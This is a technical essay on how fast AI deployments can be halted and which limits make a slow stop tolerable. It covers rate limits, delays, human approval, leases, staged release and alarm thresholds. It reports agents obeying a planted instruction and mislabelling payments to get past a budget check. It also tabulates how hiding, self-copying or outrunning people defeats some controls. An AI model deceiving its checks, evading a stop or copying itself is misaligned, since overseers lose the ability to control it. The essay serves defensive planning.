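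The time it takes to halt an AI deployment can grow as its operator adds servers, tools and suppliers, and it can grow faster than the closing time of a corroding valve. If it grew by 5% a month, a system that now halts in half the allowed time would reach the limit in a little over 14 months. The operator should therefore measure the halt time again after every large change.

The main difference from a factory is that nobody can look up the speed K for an AI agent. People walk at a fairly predictable speed, but an agent can act as fast as its software and permissions allow. However, an AI operator can choose the agent's speed, while a factory engineer has no such control over how fast people walk.

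### How much harm a stop time allows

If agents take unwanted actions at a steady rate r, they take r × T of them before a halt, where T is the time from the first unwanted action to enforcement at the last enforcement point. Drain time adds no new actions, but it determines when the last ones take effect.

Suppose 1,000 agents each make two wrong database writes a minute and the operator needs 40 minutes to stop them. By then they have made 80,000 wrong writes. If one person needs a minute to find and repair each one, the repairs take about 33 working weeks.

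The operator can also work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. If it could repair at most 4,000 writes, the fleet may make only 4,000 / 40 = 100 writes a minute. The operator could meet that limit by allowing each of the 1,000 agents one write every ten minutes, or by running 50 agents at the original speed. It could keep all 1,000 at full speed if it could stop them within two minutes, but the measured times for trading firms, cloud services and AI incidents suggest that few operators could do that without an automatic stop.

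Copies of one model often respond to the same text in the same way, so it may not be too cautious to assume that every agent goes wrong at once. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) examined recorded runs in which agents doing different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents in a group took the same outside action as a result.

The calculation changes if harm grows exponentially, for example because agents recruit other agents or start copies of themselves. If the rate starts at r₀ and doubles every g minutes, the total is

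(r₀ × g / ln 2) × (2^(T/g) − 1)

If an AI system starts at two actions a minute and its rate doubles every ten minutes, it can take about 430 actions during a 40-minute stop and about 7,400 during an 80-minute stop. Taking twice as long to stop therefore multiplies the harm by 17, whereas at a steady rate the harm would only double.

Slowing each agent down helps much less in this case. The group reaches 4,000 actions after 71 minutes, or after 81 if every agent works at half speed, so the operator gains one doubling time. A limit on the number of agents, or on their combined actions, works better because it stops the doubling. The number of agents can grow quickly, as in OpenAI's July incident, when one agent's message board attracted more than 50 others within hours.

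When a single action can do unacceptable harm, such as publishing a hospital's patient records, no stop time is short enough, so protection has to come before the action. A low error rate gives only limited protection. If an agent takes 200 actions of this kind a day and one in 10,000 is a serious mistake, the operator should expect a serious mistake about every 50 days.

### Limits that make a slow stop tolerable

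A rate limit reduces r directly, but it also slows legitimate work. It should apply to the group of agents as a whole. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert made them all buy at once, every order was within its own limit, but the group's total averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit.

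A shared budget, which charged each order for the loss likely to remain after any recovery, kept every run within the limit. But it approved only 14% of the orders during the rush, and ordinary orders afterwards had to wait for the next budget period. It also depended on agents labelling payments honestly. When they marked final payments as refundable, 77% of runs exceeded the limit.

Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once losses reached the limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. With a delay as long as the rush, they ended at 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no breaker. An operator whose information arrives late should subtract the harm that could occur during the delay from the real limit, and set the breaker to trip at that lower level. If that harm is larger than the limit, a breaker alone cannot keep the total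 within it.

A delay before an action takes effect gives the operator time to cancel it. If every action waits for W minutes and a stop order cancels everything still waiting, the number that take effect is r × (T − W), or none if W is at least T. The 80,000 wrong writes fall to 20,000 with a 30-minute delay and to zero with a 40-minute delay. However, every legitimate action waits as well, which may be fine for a refund but not for an urgent prescription. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning recovery separately for each type of action and describing it by its consequences, because restoring a file on one computer does not retract a version already released to the public.

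Saved copies can reduce the harm from each action an agent takes. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that records the state of a file or database before an agent changes it. Restoring that state cannot recall an email that has already been sent. It can also erase other people's work. In tests reported in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), restoring an old copy of a file removed edits a colleague had made after the agent's mistake. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

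Human approval moves the decision to before the action, at a cost in people's time. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools by how easily someone could undo their effects, and put 21.5% in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, 67 of the 148 ratings came out less reversible than the draft. They then applied several approval rules to recorded agent runs:

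| Approval rule | Requests per harmless run | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity actions | 0.9 | 9 |
| All actions that change something | 1.6 | 18 |
| Less reversible actions, and possible leaks after reading data | 1.6 | 29 |

The third rule caught 11 more harmful actions than the second with almost no extra approval requests, because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. At 10,000 runs a day, it would produce nearly 16,000 requests. If each took 30 seconds, a company would need about 16 people working eight hours a day to answer them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. It suggests blocking some actions outright and allowing safe ones automatically, so that people review only the rest. An operator might require approval only for payments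 to new accounts, deletion of backups and publication.

Short leases limit propagation time because a system that receives no renewal stops when its lease expires. Railways used the same principle in 1898. Perez quotes a London rule book under which a driver who had run over a warning detonator had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The harm limit determines how long a lease can be. If the fleet makes 100 writes a minute and the limit is 4,000 writes, the operator has 40 minutes to stop it. If detection and decision take 35 minutes, a lease can last no more than five minutes. Shorter leases also cause more needless stops when the renewal system fails.

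Staged release reduces the number of agents that can go wrong while a version is new. If 1% of the 1,000 agents receive an update, a 40-minute stop allows 800 wrong writes instead of 80,000. But each stage has to last longer than the likely detection time. OpenAI needed about three days to act on the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a release that went from 1% to 10% to everyone in two days would have finished before the company reacted. Staged release also delays the benefits of a good update, and a small first stage may miss problems that arise only when hundreds of agents interact.

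Automatic stops remove most of the time spent deciding whether to stop. People often fail to use a stop even when the rules require it. Perez cites a study of aircraft landings in which pilots aborted only about 3% of unstable approaches, though they were required to abort and fly around again. He also cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most agents' violations three or four steps in advance. If each step takes 30 seconds, that gives about two minutes' warning, which is ample time for software to act but rarely enough for a person who has to wake up and log in.

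*The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, recommends several switches with different measured delays. The fastest is a setting in the program's memory, which the program checks before every call to the model. A central service pushes changes to the setting, so a stop takes between milliseconds and a few seconds. The post recommends this switch only for agents that may do irreversible damage with every call, because making all switches that fast would add cost and complexity.

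### If the system hides, copies itself or outruns people

TechInformed argues that a kill switch is a weak way to enforce rules because it assumes somebody will notice a failure in time. This is a sound objection to relying on the switch alone, since a capable system might hide its actions, copy itself to other machines or finish doing harm before anyone could decide to stop it. Some of the measures would still work in such cases.

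| Measure | If it hides | If it copies itself | If it acts faster than people can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Works, but harm keeps adding up | Works where a service counts all copies together | Works |
| Delay before action | Fails if nobody notices during the delay | Works at the service that imposes it | Works if the delay is long enough |
| Human approval | Works unless the request misleads the reviewer | Works at services that require it | Works |
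| Short lease | Fails, because the controller keeps renewing | Works only for leased access | Too slow by itself |
| Staged release | Fails if it behaves well until full release | Little help after a copy escapes | Limits how many agents can act |
| Automatic stop | Fails if the monitor sees nothing | Stops only the copies within reach | Works if it checks actions beforehand |

Hiding is the hardest to deal with because it makes detection time unpredictable. An agent limited to one write every ten minutes would still make more than 1,600 in eleven and a half days, which was OpenAI's detection time in July. A cap on total writes, such as 500 before a person reviews a sample and grants more, limits the harm even if no alarm sounds. The review has to use records the agent cannot change, such as a bank's own list of payments.

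The operator can slow copying by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At ten megabits a second, copying one terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days instead of 13 minutes. This limit would not stop an agent that needs to copy only its own small program, so the operator also has to block connections to unapproved addresses. Chip licences could help with copies in other countries, but Axios reports that the think tank behind the idea expects that countries would have to coordinate to get the licensing mechanism into every advanced chip.

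An agent's speed is less of a problem when harmful actions must pass through something slower than the agent. An agent that plans a thousand payments in a second still has to wait for a bank that holds each payment for an hour. The danger is greatest where the agent already has permission to do something irreversible immediately, and removing that permission before deployment works however fast the agent is.

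These measures cannot make every deployment safe. If a system can find ways to act that its operator never listed, the operator cannot calculate r, and any limit based on r is a guess. Such a system should run only where it cannot reach the outside world.

### When to stop on an uncertain alarm

Most alarms arrive before anybody knows whether they are real. The operator can stop the system at once or let it run while staff investigate. On average, stopping at once is cheaper if

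p × h × d > c

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, h the harm per hour if it is, d the number of hours lost by waiting, and c the cost of a needless halt. Suppose a real incident would do $1 million of harm an hour, an investigation takes half an hour, and a needless halt costs $50,000. Waiting then costs p × $500,000, so the operator should stop if p is above 10%. Staff who wait until they are fairly sure are waiting too long.

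The rule treats c as a cost of stopping whether or not the alarm is real. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on alarms in security operations centres, gives a general threshold that counts the cost of a false alarm only when the alarm is false:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed alarm)

With the same figures, this threshold is 9.1%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates.

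Changing d has a larger effect. If staff can check an alarm in three minutes, waiting costs at most $50,000, so they should always check first. If the check takes five hours, the threshold falls to 1%. OpenAI's rule of pausing an activity unless staff can clear it within 30 minutes in effect caps d. When harm is growing exponentially, h should be the average rate over the waiting period rather than the current rate, which may still look small.

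The operator can also reduce c by stopping less. If blocking only payments would cost $5,000, an alarm that is 1% likely to be real justifies the block, provided that the harm would occur through payments. Refineries use a similar approach. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, describes a steam system at a British refinery that normally runs at 230°C. If the temperature reaches 280°C, a timer starts, and the control system has until the timer runs out to bring it back down. The engineers chose the delay so that a shutdown would still finish in time if the control system did nothing. A second, higher threshold guards against more severe failures.

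An AI operator could do the same. A weak alarm would block irreversible actions and start a 15-minute timer, and the system would halt fully if nobody cleared the alarm before the timer ran out. A strong alarm would halt the system at once. Detection, the 15-minute wait and propagation would all have to finish before the harm limit was reached.

Estimating p takes care because false alarms accumulate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per check will wrongly flag 40% of harmless tasks after ten checks, if the errors are independent. After 20 checks, the figure is 64%. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 tasks a day, ten of which go wrong, and the monitor catches nine. With ten checks per task, it also raises about 4,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is then about 0.2%, far below the 10% threshold for halting the whole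 fleet.

The operator could still pause only the task that caused the alarm, since that would disrupt very little. But even narrow stops can do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) examined robots that stopped and restarted their task whenever a monitor raised an alarm. In one test, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but the stops would have been worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of successful attempts had triggered a false alarm, and 7.25% did. The monitor detected real failures late, when most of the time was already lost, while its false alarms interrupted work that would have succeeded.

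A wrong estimate of p is more likely to cause a bad decision than a slightly wrong estimate of c. Operators should therefore record how many past alarms of each type turned out to be real. For a new system with no such record, they will have to start with a low threshold and narrow stops that cause little disruption.

### A switch can make things worse

An operator with a kill switch can be tempted to take more risk. If a company cuts its stop time from 40 minutes to 20 and then doubles the number of agents, an incident does as much harm as before. The incident does more harm if the 20 minutes came from a drill that left out detection. The company should set its limits by the slowest complete stop time it can support with evidence, and use an assumed detection time where it has no measurement. Rate limits, delays and approvals still protect the company if the switch is slower than expected.

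Attackers may also target the switch. In 2017, investigators found malicious software called Triton in what press reports identified as a Saudi petrochemical plant. Perez explains that it could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and that people discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who disabled an AI operator's stop command in this way might go unnoticed until the operator tried to use the command. Leases would still work, and so would a bank's own limits on payments, since the bank runs them.

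An attacker can also use the switch to cause an unnecessary halt, the danger the Washington Examiner commentary emphasises. Leases make this easier because the attacker only has to block the renewals. One compromise is to let any trained employee stop a single agent or block one type of action, but require two people to halt the whole service. Involving a second person adds decision time, so the operator should include that time in its calculations and keep a narrow stop available in the meantime.

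### Hospitals and firms that depend on the system

A needless halt harms everybody who relies on the system. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restore the plants, and the population has no other supply for days. A halt can also remove something that safety depends on. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down a burning locomotive that had been supplying the air brakes of a parked oil train. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

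McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, tells organisations to have a shutdown plan that lists each task the AI does, how long the task can wait, and who or what will take over. The plan should also identify tasks that staff need to finish before a halt. According to Perez, when the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". An AI operator could similarly block new medication orders at a hospital but let the hospital finish the one in progress, unless that order is the danger.

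Good preparation makes early stops easier to justify. Suppose a halt costs a group of hospitals $100,000 an hour until staff have switched to their backup. If the switch takes half an hour, c is $50,000 and the threshold in the earlier example is 10%. If it takes four hours, c is $400,000 and the threshold rises to 80%. An operator with a slow backup can therefore be forced to keep running a system that is probably dangerous.

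The easiest backup is often another AI model, but it should not automatically inherit the first model's permissions, which is what happened when Fable was replaced at Notion. If the cause of a halt is unclear, the backup should start with permission only to read and draft, and staff should approve its actions until they know what went wrong. A model from another company protects against a withdrawal or outage at the first company, but it protects less against faults in the agent's instructions or tools, which both models would use.

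When an AI agent is halted, people will have to take over some of its work. Suppose an agent handles 600 referral letters a day at a hospital, and staff can handle 200 by hand. A three-day halt leaves 1,200 letters waiting. If the agent can process 800 a day when it returns, clearing the backlog takes another six days. An 18-day outage like Fable's would leave 7,200 letters. The hospital should decide in advance how to choose the 200 letters staff will handle each day, and have staff practise often enough that they can still do the work without the agent.
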